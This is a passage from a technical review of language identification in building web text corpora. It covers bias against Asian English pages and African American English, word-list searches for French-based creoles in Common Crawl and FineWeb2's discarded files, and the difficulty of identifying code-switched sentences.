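Only the fastText cutoff in the test is close to one that builders of current corpora use. The CLD2 and CLD3 cutoffs were much stricter than those used for the Pile or mC4, so their removal rates show which pages score lowest but not which pages were filtered out of those corpora.

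Filtering with CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Common quality rules, which check things like page length and repeated text, removed 31% of Eastern Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones, a ratio of 1.2. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the quality rules removed far more pages overall.

Subject matter explains part of the regional difference. Nearly 30% of the Eastern Asian websites were in a topic group about production and equipment, which all four identifiers scored low. Pages in such groups often list product names and specifications, so they contain few ordinary sentences for an identifier to recognise. Lucy and colleagues therefore used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The table shows how much each factor changes a page's English score, in standard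 deviations. The figures for continents are relative to Africa, and the "core" English-speaking countries are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand.

| Factor | fastText | CLD2 | CLD3 | langdetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | −0.152 | −0.164 | −0.174 | −0.071 |
| Americas | −0.078 | −0.047 | −0.021 | −0.025 |
| Europe | −0.004 | −0.050 | −0.002 | −0.027 |
| Oceania | −0.057 | −0.059 | −0.033 | −0.038 |
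| Core English-speaking country | +0.112 | +0.098 | +0.069 | +0.053 |
| Each doubling of page length | +0.206 | +0.015 | +0.125 | +0.055 |

Comparing two countries means adding up the rows that apply to each. With fastText, a US page gets −0.078 for the Americas and +0.112 for a core country, for a total of +0.034. An Indian page on the same topic and of the same length gets −0.152, so the difference is 0.186 standard deviations. This effect is small enough that an Indian page twice as long as the US one would score slightly higher.

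Asia has the lowest coefficient with every identifier, but African pages come within 0.06 of US ones on all four, so English from outside the core countries does not always score low. The researchers also sorted countries into four levels by the role of English there and found that scores overlapped considerably between levels.

Lucy and colleagues also found no reliable link with national wealth once they excluded China, which has a very large economy and often the most removals. This does not contradict Jurgens and colleagues' finding about the poorest social groups. Lucy and colleagues measured wealth by a country's total economic output, which makes India look richer than Switzerland, and a national figure cannot separate rich and poor writers within a country.

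Lucy and colleagues examined low-scoring pages paragraph by paragraph and found two explanations. Sometimes the identifier mistook English for another language, particularly if the text contained names of products, people or places outside the English-speaking world. Other pages did contain another language, such as Chinese on pages from Eastern Asia or Polish on pages from Eastern Europe. For example, a hotel in Osaka might describe its rooms in both English and Japanese. A filter could discard that page for the same reason as the Texan blogger's post, even if its English is standard.

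Better training text might fix the first of these two causes, but to fix the second, a pipeline would have to label paragraphs separately. Lucy and colleagues did not report how many low-scoring pages belonged to each type, so the regional gap does not show how well identifiers handle Asian varieties of English.

Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages on all four identifiers. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because organisations can pay editors and individuals write more informally. FastText's cutoff removed 8% of individuals' pages and 10% of organisations' pages, and individuals had significantly higher fastText scores in 84% of topic groups. Informal writing therefore does not seem to put personal websites at a disadvantage in general, although most of these sites are probably not in a dialect that differs much from standard English.

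*AboutMe* includes only pages that fastText had scored above 0.5 for English, so it is missing the English pages that scored lower, as Lucy and colleagues acknowledge. Asian pages seem likely to be overrepresented among those too, given the scores of the pages that remain, which would make the full regional gap larger than the measured one.

### African American English in finished corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for AAE, which it calls African American Language, in 12 mostly English corpora. It counted a document as AAE if that was the most likely category under the demographic model from the Twitter studies. The table shows some of the results, next to each corpus's language filter.

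| Corpus | Language filter | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | fastText, 0.5 | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | fastText, 0.65 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | langdetect, 0.99 | 0.11% |
| C4 | langdetect, 0.99 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | fastText, 0.65 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | fastText, 0.65 | 0.0009% |

The shares of AAE are tiny, and the language filter does not explain the differences between them. RefinedWeb and FineWeb both require a fastText score of 0.65, yet RefinedWeb has four times FineWeb's share. FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages from FineWeb without any further language test, and its share is about thirty times lower. Later filtering steps can therefore greatly reduce the share even when they don't use language identification.

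C4 allows a more exact comparison because one version was made without the blocklist. That version has 447,032 documents labelled AAE, and the ordinary version has 280,604. The blocklist therefore removed 37% of the AAE documents but only about 8% of all documents, in line with what Dodge and colleagues found. Like their audit, this comparison does not measure losses to language identification.

A low share of African American English (AAE) also doesn't prove that a filter removed a lot of it. Much AAE is spoken, or written in messages and on social media that may never reach Common Crawl. If only one web page in a thousand contained AAE, even a perfect pipeline would produce a share of 0.1%. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

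The shares are also uncertain, because the researchers applied a model built from tweets to much longer web documents. Three native speakers of AAE checked 1,054 of the C4 documents. They found AAE features in 44.7% of those the model gave a 0.5 to 0.6 probability of being AAE, but in 23.0% of those above 0.9. Weighted by the number of documents at each level, about 42% of the documents above 0.5 contained AAE. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The true share could be well below the published one, or above it if the model missed a lot of AAE.

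Deas and colleagues also tested filters directly. They took two equal-sized groups of documents from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of Common Crawl text. The demographic model gave each document in one group an African American probability of at least 0.8, and each document in the other a white probability of at least 0.8. They ran 16 filters on both groups. Thirteen of the filters, including a fastText filter for English like the one in RefinedWeb, favoured the white-aligned documents.

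Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a corpus's language filter on AAE web pages, but it compares average scores, which do not show how many documents a threshold would remove. If the two groups averaged 0.90 and 0.95, a threshold of 0.65 might remove hardly anything from either, or it might remove a small set of very low-scoring AAE pages.

Length could also account for some of the difference, since the white-aligned documents were about 1.5 times as long. If fastText's scores rise with length as they did in *AboutMe*, the extra length alone would raise these documents' scores by about 0.13 standard deviations. The native speakers' checks of C4 also suggest that many of the supposed AAE documents were lists of names and keywords. Such lists probably score low for English whatever dialect their author speaks.

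### From tweets to web pages

The clearest evidence that identifiers miss AAE comes from studies of Twitter, but corpus builders mostly filter web pages, which give identifiers far more text. In the tests by Deas and colleagues, the AAE-labelled web documents were on average 26 times as long as the tweets. In the 2017 study, error rates on AA-aligned tweets were 12% to 46% for the shortest tweets and 0.5% to 3.8% for the longest. If errors keep falling as texts get longer, identifiers should give the wrong top label to very few pages written mainly in AAE.

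The few errors that remain could still fall mostly on AAE. Langid.py missed about as many short white-aligned tweets as short AA-aligned ones. Among tweets of more than 15 words, it missed about 95 of the 2,500 AA-aligned tweets and five of the 2,500 white-aligned ones, a ratio of 19 to one. The ratio also grew with length for the IBM and Microsoft services, to about five to one, although the Microsoft figure is based on only a handful of tweets. The gap in percentage points shrinks on longer text because error rates fall for both groups, but they fall by a larger proportion for white-aligned tweets.

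Longer text may also help fastText less than it helped langid.py. Langid.py adds up the evidence from all the letter sequences, so weak evidence for English in each sentence becomes near-certainty over a whole page. FastText averages its embeddings. A longer page makes the average steadier, but if the evidence for English is weak in every sentence, it stays weak for the page. FastText's scores did rise with page length in *AboutMe*, though perhaps partly because short pages contain a higher proportion of menus and names.

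Web pages also mix dialects more than tweets do. A page of song lyrics or forum posts in AAE usually has menus, notices and headings in standard English, which would raise the page's score for English. A tweet has no such surrounding text. A wrong top label is therefore less likely on a page than on a tweet, and the pages most at risk are probably short ones with little standard English around the dialect.

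Most of the Twitter tests counted a tweet as a success if English was the top label, whatever its score, so their error rates exclude correctly labelled text that a corpus would discard for scoring below its threshold. When missing labels counted as errors, the loss from Twitter's own identifier roughly tripled for both groups, and the gap between them widened. In *AboutMe*, a tenth of the pages that fastText scored above 0.5 scored below 0.68, so the choice of threshold affects a fair number of web pages. The number of those pages in AAE is unknown.

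None of these studies measured recall for a dialect of English on web pages at the threshold used for an actual corpus. To measure it, researchers would need to have speakers identify AAE pages without the help of a language identifier, then count how many of those pages score at least 0.65 with fastText. The tweets were reliably English, but they were too short to stand in for web pages and were not tested against a threshold. The pages in *AboutMe* and RedPajama-v2 had already passed a language filter.

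There is even less evidence about other dialects. Joshi and colleagues list examples of language technology doing worse on dialects, but only the 2016 study of AAE is about language identification. They note that recent research on other tasks has begun to cover Indian and Singaporean English. Singlish, the informal form of Singaporean English, has sentences like "Inside tent can not see leh!" *AboutMe* includes 335,000 websites from India, 31,000 from Singapore and 30,000 from Nigeria, but sorts them by country, not dialect. A Singaporean law firm's website in standard English counts the same as a blog in Singlish, so a high average score for Singapore would not show that identifiers recognise Singlish as English.

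## Searches for creoles in web crawls and discarded pages

Missing creole text is easier to search for than missing dialect text because many creoles have their own spellings, which a program can look for without identifying the language first. In *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) searched for six French-based creoles in three finished corpora, the text discarded from one of them, and a whole Common Crawl snapshot.

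### What makes a creole hard to recognise

A creole takes most of its vocabulary from a widely spoken related language, so an identifier with no label for the creole will often label it as that language. Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *On Language Models for Creoles*, scored sentences in three creoles with fastText's lid.176. A Nigerian Pidgin sentence beginning "Pikin wey like to play wit wetin no dey common" contains two words of Portuguese origin, *pikin* ("child") and *sabi* ("know"), but lid.176 gave English a score of 87.46% and Portuguese 0.23%.

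If whole pages of Pidgin score that high, they pass FineWeb's English test, so the FineWeb2 pipeline never ran GlotLID on them, even though GlotLID has a label for Pidgin. Any Pidgin in FineWeb2 therefore comes from the pages that lid.176 scored lowest for English.

The Singlish sentence "treat him makah lah" scored 88.19% for English and 4.34% for Malay, the source of *makah* (usually *makan*, "eat"). Lent and colleagues count Singlish as a creole. Many linguists consider it a form of English, in which case the English label is right and an English corpus should keep the sentence.

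Creoles also vary a lot between speakers. Lent and colleagues quote two Singlish sentences, "John sibei hum sup one" and "John very buaya sia", which both mean that John is very lecherous. A Chinese speaker is more likely to write the first and a Malay speaker the second, and the two sentences share only the word *John*.

Spelling is often unsettled too. A Haitian text message in the same study begins with *Infomation*, which is closer to the French word than to the standard Haitian spelling, *enfòmasyon*. The identifier gave French a score of only 3.50% on this message. Lent and colleagues suggest that such low scores may occur because the identifier has a separate label for Haitian Creole. But across their Haitian sentences, the third most common label was Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. None of these figures measures recall, because they chose the sentences as examples and used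 the scores to sort training data.

Dent and colleagues cite a Mauritian newspaper comment that begins "Zot jette tou zot saleté derrière ene bus-stop". Most of its content words have French or English spellings, but the grammar and many of the short words are Mauritian Creole. GlotLID labelled it correctly, but gave the same label to an angry social media post in French, whose author wrote *k* for *qu* and used *bande*, which resembles the Mauritian plural marker *bann*.

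The French-based creoles are also close to one another. There are between 10 and 20 of them, depending on how they are divided, with about 15 million speakers in total, two-thirds of whom speak Haitian Creole. The phrase "All human beings are born free", from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is "Tout moun fèt lib" in Haitian Creole and "Tout moun né lib" in Lesser Antillean Creole, a chain of dialects spoken on islands such as Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint Lucia. The French version, "Tous les êtres humains naissent libres", is much further from both.

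An identifier can also have a label for a creole but none for its relatives. *KréyoLID* (2025), an earlier version of Dent and colleagues' paper, notes that AfroLID covers Mauritian and Seychellois Creole but does not distinguish them from French or Haitian Creole.

### Creole pages in GlotCC

Kargaran and colleagues used GlotLID to build GlotCC, a corpus of 684.7 million documents. In that corpus, Dent and colleagues counted 49 pages in Réunion Creole and 100 in Lesser Antillean Creole, although both languages have active online communities.

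Identification errors may explain only part of this. GlotCC covers one full Common Crawl snapshot and parts of two others. FineWeb2 also used GlotLID but drew on 96 snapshots, and it kept about 7,900 documents in Réunion Creole. Kargaran and colleagues also call their filtering aggressive and acknowledge that it may have excluded some text in the languages they wanted. For example, they removed text that mentioned JavaScript or a privacy policy, which could easily affect an ordinary creole blog.

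Kargaran and colleagues checked samples of the remaining text in 653 languages and found that an average of 93% was correctly labelled.

They also compared GlotLID with the identifier from NLLB, Meta's translation project, on about 1% of another snapshot. They randomly sampled 20 rare-language pages on which the two disagreed. GlotLID was right on 13 of them, including 10 that the NLLB identifier had missed altogether. The NLLB identifier was right on five, including two that GlotLID had missed. The comparison does not include pages that both missed.

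### Searching by word list

Dent and colleagues observe that almost every page in a crawl is irrelevant to someone who wants Réunion Creole. Working out whether an irrelevant page is in Danish or Norwegian wastes computing time, so their program looks only for signs of the wanted language and discards pages without them.

The signs come from lists of up to 1,000 words that Caswell and colleagues had published for each language. These words are common in the language and uncommon on the internet as a whole. The top five for Mauritian Creole are *zot*, *pou*, *bann*, *finn* and *dimoun*. The program handles each page as follows:

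1. It splits the page at the spaces and makes a set of the different words.
2. It counts how many of those words are on the creole list. This is the page's score.
3. It discards the page if the score is below a chosen minimum, such as five.
4. It compares the remaining pages with a second list, made up of words typical of noise, and discards those with too many matches.
5. It ranks the pages that are left, with the highest scores first.

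Each word counts once, however often it appears. A page that repeats *bann* fifty times gets one point for it, so a single accidental match does much less damage than the repeated "essay" did in the Google crawl.

The second list has five words, all typical of pornographic sites, and the program rejects any page with two or more of them. Dent and colleagues added it after their first searches returned a lot of machine-translated pornography. They decided against a similar list of French words because it would have removed bilingual pages, such as books in French and creole, and much of what people publish in these languages is bilingual.

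A further step ranks individual lines by the number of list words divided by the line's length in characters. The song lyric "Sé nou ki ka pwan fè" has six list words in 20 characters and scores 0.3. A long passage in Filipino that matched three words by chance scored 0.005, close to the cutoff Dent and colleagues chose. This step can find a creole quotation on a page mostly in another language.

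### A test on French Guianese Creole

Dent and colleagues measured recall and false positives on 200 Wikipedia articles in French Guianese Creole and 9,800 in French. They left out any French article containing the word "créole", since it might quote text in the creole. The table shows the results for different minimum scores, with precision calculated from their counts.

| Minimum number of list words | Creole articles found | French articles wrongly included | Recall | Precision |
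|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 1,068 | 98.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 176 | 38 | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | 158 | 4 | 79% | 98% |
| 10 | 118 | 0 | 59% | 100% |
| 15 | 44 | 0 | 22% | 100% |

The minimum works like a confidence threshold. Raising it from one word to five removes nearly all the French articles, but also 39 creole ones. Raising it from five to ten removes the last four French articles and another 40 creole ones. Most of the creole articles removed are probably short, since a short text has room for few different words.

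GlotLID was more accurate, finding 91% of the creole articles and wrongly including no French ones, though the test favoured it because its training text included Wikipedia. When Dent and colleagues allowed it only three labels (French, English and French Guianese Creole), its recall rose to 100%. It must therefore have given the 18 articles it had missed labels outside those three, quite possibly those of sister creoles. Three labels would be too few for a real crawl, because GlotLID would have to give a Haitian Creole page one of them.

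The word search took 0.46 seconds to process the 10,000 articles, while GlotLID took 114 seconds. Searching for three creoles at once added 0.05 seconds.

Splitting a page at the spaces leaves punctuation attached, so *mwen* followed by a comma does not match *mwen* on the list. Separating the punctuation first raised recall by one article, but it nearly doubled the running time and doubled the false positive rate.

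Creole made up 2% of this test, far more than its share of the web. If one web page in a million were in French Guianese Creole and the error rates stayed the same, a minimum of five words would give a precision of about 0.2%. A minimum of ten words produced no false positives in 9,800 French articles, but this shows with fair confidence only that the false positive rate is below about 0.03%, which could still mean almost 800,000 wrong pages out of 2.6 billion. Dent and colleagues therefore use the minimum to reduce the number of pages and rely on the ranking to find the creole among those that remain.

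### Creole text in FineWeb2's removed files

The next test was whether the word search could find creole text that existing pipelines had already found. With a minimum of five words, it recovered more than 95% of the documents in most creole collections from MADLAD-400, GlotCC and FineWeb2, including about 47 of GlotCC's 49 pages in Réunion Creole. These documents are easier cases than the Wikipedia articles because an identifier had already recognised all of them and they had passed other filters.

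The main exception was Mauritian Creole in FineWeb2, where only 38% of the documents passed. Dent and colleagues looked at the rest and concluded that most of it was noise. One document, from a French bicycle shop, consisted of product terms and stray HTML tags, including the list tag *li*, which is also a Mauritian word. FineWeb2 therefore contains far fewer documents in Mauritian Creole than the 20,400 it labels that way.

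Penedo and colleagues had also released the documents that their filters removed, still grouped by GlotLID's labels. Dent and colleagues ran the same search on these documents. The table gives the number of documents, rounded to the nearest hundred. Lesser Antillean Creole has two rows because it has two language codes, *acf* for Saint Lucia and *gcf* for Guadeloupe.

| Creole | Kept in FineWeb2 | Kept and passed the search | Removed from FineWeb2 | Removed but passed the search |
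|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser Antillean (*acf*) | 1,100 | 900 | 109,000 | 7,400 |
| Lesser Antillean (*gcf*) | 2,800 | 2,800 | 10,900 | 3,000 |
| French Guianese | 900 | 900 | 5,600 | 1,800 |
| Haitian | 224,400 | 222,800 | 4,466,700 | 351,000 |
| Seychellois | 3,500 | 3,100 | 233,900 | 2,500 |
| Mauritian | 20,400 | 7,800 | 807,000 | 6,900 |
| Réunion | 7,900 | 7,400 | 7,800 | 3,500 |

Under the code *acf*, the removed files had about eight times as many passing documents as the kept corpus. This is the most extreme case in the table, but the split between the two codes exaggerates it, because earlier projects were inconsistent about which code they used for text from Martinique and Dominica. Combined, the two rows have 10,400 passing documents in the removed files and 3,700 in the kept ones, a ratio of about three to one.

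Adding the removed documents that passed the search would nearly double the usable Mauritian corpus and make the Haitian one about two and a half times as large. Most of the removals were correct, however. Fewer than 1% of the removed Mauritian documents passed the search, but the filters had removed so many that those that passed contained almost as much text as the whole usable corpus.

GlotLID had given these documents a creole label, usually the right one, before FineWeb2's filters removed them. The table does not count the language identifiers' own mistakes, because a page of Réunion Creole that GlotLID labelled as French, or that lid.176 had already accepted as English, is in neither the kept nor the removed Réunion files.

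The way Penedo and colleagues set their filters may explain some of the removals. They chose the cutoffs for several quality rules by measuring a reference text in each language, and for one group of rules they picked cutoffs that would remove 10% of that text. The reference text was Wikipedia or, for languages without one, the text used to train GlotLID, which for small languages is largely scripture. Song lyrics have short lines and a lot of repetition, so they would look abnormal compared with a Bible. Dent and colleagues found many lyrics, as well as Bible translations, among the Lesser Antillean documents, but they do not say which filter removed which documents, so this explanation is untested.

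It is also unclear how many of the passing documents are useful. One author, who knows the languages, read through the results and judged that most were in the right creole or a close relative from the same region. A small portion was in other languages, including Hiligaynon, from the Philippines, and French spelled as it sounds. Nobody else checked these judgements, and the paper gives no error rate for them. The search also cannot distinguish human writing from machine translation. This matters most for Haitian Creole, which online translation tools have supported for years. Some of the 351,000 documents could therefore be automatic translations that a corpus builder would rather leave out.

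### Searching a whole snapshot

Dent and colleagues had to search unsorted text to find pages that GlotLID had never labelled as creole. They ran the word search on the December 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, which has 2.6 billion pages and 21 terabytes of text.

The search took between two and four and a half hours. They compare this with the 340 hours that Kargaran and colleagues estimated for GlotLID on a similar snapshot, and conclude that their method is at least 50 to 100 times faster. Part of that difference comes from hardware, because they used 288 processors and the GlotLID estimate assumed 48. Per processor, the word search handled up to 1,258 pages a second, compared with about 54 in the GlotLID estimate, so it is closer to 10 to 25 times faster. The search still took less time than preparing the snapshot, which took 19 hours to copy from the United States to Europe and another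 eight to decompress.

When pages had to contain at least five words from the French Guianese list, the search kept 116 gigabytes, about 0.55% of the text. Raising the minimum to ten words reduced this to 15 gigabytes. In the Wikipedia test, the same list with the five-word minimum wrongly included only 0.04% of the French articles. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because one measures bytes and the other counts articles, and a very long page is more likely to contain five listed words by chance. Even so, the open web clearly produced many more accidental matches than Wikipedia.

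The ranking separated most of the creole from the rest. The highest-scoring pages were reliably in the wanted creole or a closely related language. Pages in the middle included much Catalan, Hindi in Latin script and English with odd spacing. Low-scoring pages mostly contained noise or a short quotation.

The creoles were hard to separate because they share common words. *Pou*, for example, is among the top five words for Haitian, Lesser Antillean and Mauritian Creole, so a page in one of them also scores points for the other two. Dent and colleagues removed pages that scored higher on another creole's list and used web addresses to exclude known sources, such as a newspaper from Réunion. They call telling the creoles apart the "last kilometer problem" and do not claim to have solved it.

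The overlap can also be useful. The search for Lesser Antillean Creole turned up a song lyric in Louisiana Creole, "Mo té linmé dé bèl moushwa". A conventional pipeline would have labelled the line as another language because it has no label for Louisiana Creole.

Dent and colleagues report several hundred reliable documents with scores above 30 for both Lesser Antillean and Mauritian Creole. GlotCC had only 100 Lesser Antillean pages, from slightly more than one snapshot. A page needs more than 30 different list words to score that high, so their counts exclude short pages. These counts are the best sign in the study that creole pages are lost before quality filtering.

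Comparing the two searches does not show how many creole documents GlotLID misses, because they covered different snapshots and GlotCC's strict filters may have removed pages that GlotLID had labelled correctly. Dent and colleagues do not report which labels GlotLID would give to the several hundred documents. Running it on them would be a fairly easy way to find out how many it fails to recognise. That would still not give GlotLID's recall for the whole web, because nobody has counted all the creole pages there and the word search also misses some (21% in the Wikipedia test, at the lower of the two minimums used on the snapshot).

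### Nigerian Pidgin and Jamaican Patois

The method suits French-based creoles because their standard spellings differ from French. The French *pour* ("for") becomes *pou*, so one short, common word is enough to tell a creole from French. Nigerian Pidgin has fewer such words because many of its words are spelled as in English. In "I dey go market", only *dey* would stand out, and it is also a common spelling of *they* in dialectal English.

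Dent and colleagues found that many of the supposedly distinctive words on the Pidgin list were standard English words about crime and pop culture. A page of English celebrity news could therefore score well, while a Pidgin page about farming might not. Removing the English words from the list would reduce the false positives but leave few common words to search for. Penedo and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own lists for English-based pidgins, and the builders of CommonLID had to exempt Pidgin from a filter meant to remove English.

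Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole, has the same problem. For both languages, Dent and colleagues suggest searching for short phrases as well as single words. *No dey* ("is not" or "is not there") is a good candidate, because standard English never puts *no* before a verb in this way. They tried a few such phrases and say that these can improve coverage, but they give no figures. Counting every two-word phrase on every page would lose much of the speed that makes the method attractive, so they would need a way to check only the useful ones.

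A search for Pidgin would also have to cover more than FineWeb2 and its removed files. If Pidgin pages often score as high for English as the sentence in Lent and colleagues' example, many of them will be in FineWeb, among billions of English pages.

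## Tests on code-switched text

A sentence that mixes two languages has two correct labels, so an identifier that gives one label per text cannot be fully right about it. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) quotes a tweet that switches from English to Spanish: "delete that tweet. . . ya lo hize" ("I already did it"). If an identifier labels the tweet as only one of these languages, the corpus for the other loses it. Both corpora could lose it, like the Texan blogger's post, if neither language reaches the threshold.

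### Words, lines and pages

Labelling each word separately works well when there are only two possible languages. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of research on mixed text, cites an F1 of 98.43% for a Spanish-English word labeller trained on annotated examples and 92.23% for one trained only on Wikipedia. On the open web, however, a word could be in any of hundreds of languages, and some words have no clear language. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) puts names, punctuation and words built from parts of two languages in a class called "Other".

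Borrowed words cause a lot of disagreement about what counts as code-switching. In "hoy me siento bien senior" ("today I feel really senior"), another example from Burchell and colleagues, *senior* could be a switch into English or a word that Spanish has borrowed. The choice can greatly change a count. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) describes a search for Kazakh-Russian mixing in 241,576 Telegram messages. A simple rule flagged the 27,628 messages that contained both Kazakh and Russian letters. A manual check found that only 460 of them switched languages, and that Kazakh with many Russian loanwords had inflated the count. Using this rule to remove mixed text would have wrongly discarded about 27,000 messages.

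English words in another language's training text can also mislead an identifier, as they may have done with Dagbani. *MixLID* (2026), which introduces a word-level identifier, therefore left out single-language examples in non-Latin scripts if they had three or more English letters in a row, apart from listed abbreviations. It could not apply this rule to languages that use the Latin alphabet.

Labelling whole lines avoids decisions about single words, but it works only if writers change language between lines. If the Texan blogger's post alternates English and Spanish sentences, line labels will be right, while a single label for the page would miss one of the languages. A line label is still incomplete for the tweet, which mixes languages within a line.

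The number of pages counted as mixed depends on how much of a second language a page must contain to qualify. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored every sentence with fastText and averaged the scores over each page, giving longer sentences more weight. They calculated the entropy of the two languages' shares, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 for a page in one language and highest for an even split. They treated pages above 0.1 as possibly bilingual. With natural logarithms, a page reaches that level when the second language has about 2% of the total score. About 5% of their sample from FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2 was above the threshold, and a language model confirmed about 2% of the whole sample as bilingual.

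Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, counted a page as code-switched if it contained even one switched word. They found English-Chinese mixing in 0.4% of FineWeb-Edu but in about half of a comparable Chinese corpus, where many of the switches were names such as Microsoft.

### A set of languages for each sentence

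Burchell and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to collect code-switched text from the web. They had identifiers give each sentence a set of languages, such as English and Spanish, without saying which words belonged to which. The set can have a single member, so the method also covers ordinary text. They compared three models:

- OpenLID normally returns only its top label. Here they accepted every label that scored above 0.3, so a sentence could get up to three labels or none.
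- MultiLID, which they trained on the same text, gives each language an independent score, so a high score for Spanish does not force English down. It always returns the top label and adds a second if that score is at least two standard deviations above the sentence's average.
- Franc covers 414 languages and compares a text's three-letter sequences with a profile of each language. It returns a second label if that language is almost as close as the first.

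Four of the six test sets came from social media. The Chinese-English set consisted of transcribed conversations, and volunteers created the Basque-Spanish set by rewriting chatbot sentences in a mixture of the two languages. A prediction was an exact match only if it included every language in the sentence and no others. The last three columns give the percentage of exact matches on mixed sentences only.

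| Languages | Sentences in the test set | Share that are mixed | MultiLID | OpenLID | Franc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-English | 376 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indonesian-English | 825 | 93.5% | 15.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Basque-Spanish | 2,304 | 59.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Spanish-English | 3,247 | 35.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Chinese-English | 9,869 | 27.8% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Standard and Egyptian Arabic | 1,107 | 14.5% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 0% |

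On FLORES-200, where every sentence is in one language, OpenLID got 92.6% exactly right and MultiLID 86.1%.

OpenLID usually found one of the two languages and missed the other. On the Turkish-English set, it recognised 95.2% of the Turkish but only 3.2% of the English, and it labelled 341 of the 376 sentences as Turkish only. (The paper lists that count under MultiLID, but its other figures indicate that the two columns are swapped.) It gave no label to 12% of the mixed Spanish-English sentences because no language scored above 0.3.

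Scores for a whole test set can hide these failures. MultiLID got an exact match on 50.8% of the full Chinese-English set because most of the sentences were in one language. Franc had the highest score on the full Arabic set, 69.1%, even though it has no label for Egyptian Arabic. It labelled nearly everything as Standard Arabic, which was often correct.

Burchell and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was good enough to build a corpus of mixed text. OpenLID and Franc would miss nearly all of it, and MultiLID would find slightly more but add too many wrong labels. On FLORES-200, MultiLID returned an average of 1.11 labels per sentence, so it gave a second label to about 11% of single-language sentences. If 1% of web sentences are mixed, a sample of 100,000 would contain 99,000 single-language sentences, and MultiLID would wrongly mark about 10,900 of them as mixed. At its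 Turkish-English rate, it would find the right pair of languages for about 60 of the 1,000 mixed sentences.

"Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think" attributes much of the failure on code-switched text to character n-grams, which represent short switches poorly. Stretched spellings added to the errors. OpenLID labelled a Turkish-English sentence ending in "cool kids of bursaaaaa" as Latvian, and MultiLID labelled it as Latgalian and Wolof. Both models were also trained mainly on formal text, so the informal style of the tests may account for some of the errors.

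### Masking the dominant language

The second language in a sentence often does not have the second-highest score. One sentence in the Turkish-English set begins "bir kahve dükkanında geçen film tadında güzel bir şarkıya ayrılsın gece" and ends "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID ranks Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian. English is fifteenth. Several of these languages are close relatives of Turkish and share many letter sequences with it, so lowering the threshold would add North Azerbaijani well before English.

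Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *MaskLID*, get round this by hiding the Turkish words and running the identifier again, which requires no new training. For this sentence, the method works as follows:

1. The program uses the identifier's own weights to score each word for every language.
2. It runs the identifier on the whole sentence and gets Turkish.
3. It masks every word that has Turkish among its three highest-scoring languages. This leaves "film falling in love at a coffee shop". (*Film* is a word in both languages.)
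4. It checks that more than 20 bytes of text remain, which is about 20 unaccented letters, because identifiers are unreliable on shorter texts.
5. It runs the identifier on the remaining words. OpenLID now gives English a confidence score of 0.9999.
6. It stops after two rounds and returns Turkish and English.

The third step also removes the words that made Azerbaijani look likely, if Turkish is also among their top three languages. As a safeguard, the program checks that the words it associates with Turkish score at least 0.9 for Turkish on their own.

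Kargaran and colleagues tested MaskLID with OpenLID and with a version of GlotLID limited to about 200 languages. The table shows how many mixed sentences each combination labelled with exactly the right pair of languages. OpenLID has no labels for Hindi or Nepali in Latin script.

| Languages | Mixed sentences | GlotLID alone | GlotLID with MaskLID | OpenLID alone | OpenLID with MaskLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
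| Turkish-English | 333 | 4 | 91 | 4 | 68 |
| Basque-Spanish | 440 | 9 | 43 | 9 | 47 |
| Hindi-English | 253 | 5 | 29 | – | – |
| Nepali-English | 712 | 0 | 22 | – | – |

MaskLID found far more mixed sentences than the identifiers alone, but it still missed almost three-quarters of the Turkish-English ones and about nine-tenths or more of the others. The sentences it missed tended to contain little English. In the Turkish-English sentences that GlotLID with MaskLID labelled as Turkish only, the English part averaged 18 bytes, compared with 42 in those it got right. One of the missed sentences had a single English word, *status*. Removing the length limit would not have helped, because OpenLID labels that word alone as Norwegian Nynorsk and GlotLID as Kinyarwanda.

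The method also produced false positives. With MaskLID, GlotLID added a second language to 31 of 508 English sentences and 12 of 197 Nepali ones, about 6% of each. Without MaskLID, the number was four for both languages. Raising the minimum length from 20 to 25 bytes removed 14 of the English false positives but reduced the number of Turkish-English sentences found from 91 to 67. None of the false positives involved one of the four language pairs in the table, so the method may be more useful for finding one particular mixture than for finding all of them.

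### Assigning all the words together

Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found a weakness in MaskLID, which relies on scores for single words that GlotLID was never trained to produce. On a sample of test sentences, GlotLID gave the right language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. The average for single words rose to 0.50 with LiteLID, a new identifier they trained on both sentences and single words in 125 Latin-script languages.

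MaskLID also cannot correct an early mistake. In a Wolof-French sentence, it labelled the French words *vraiment* ("really") and *préssion* ("pressure") as Wolof in the first round, which left too little French to recognise in the second round.

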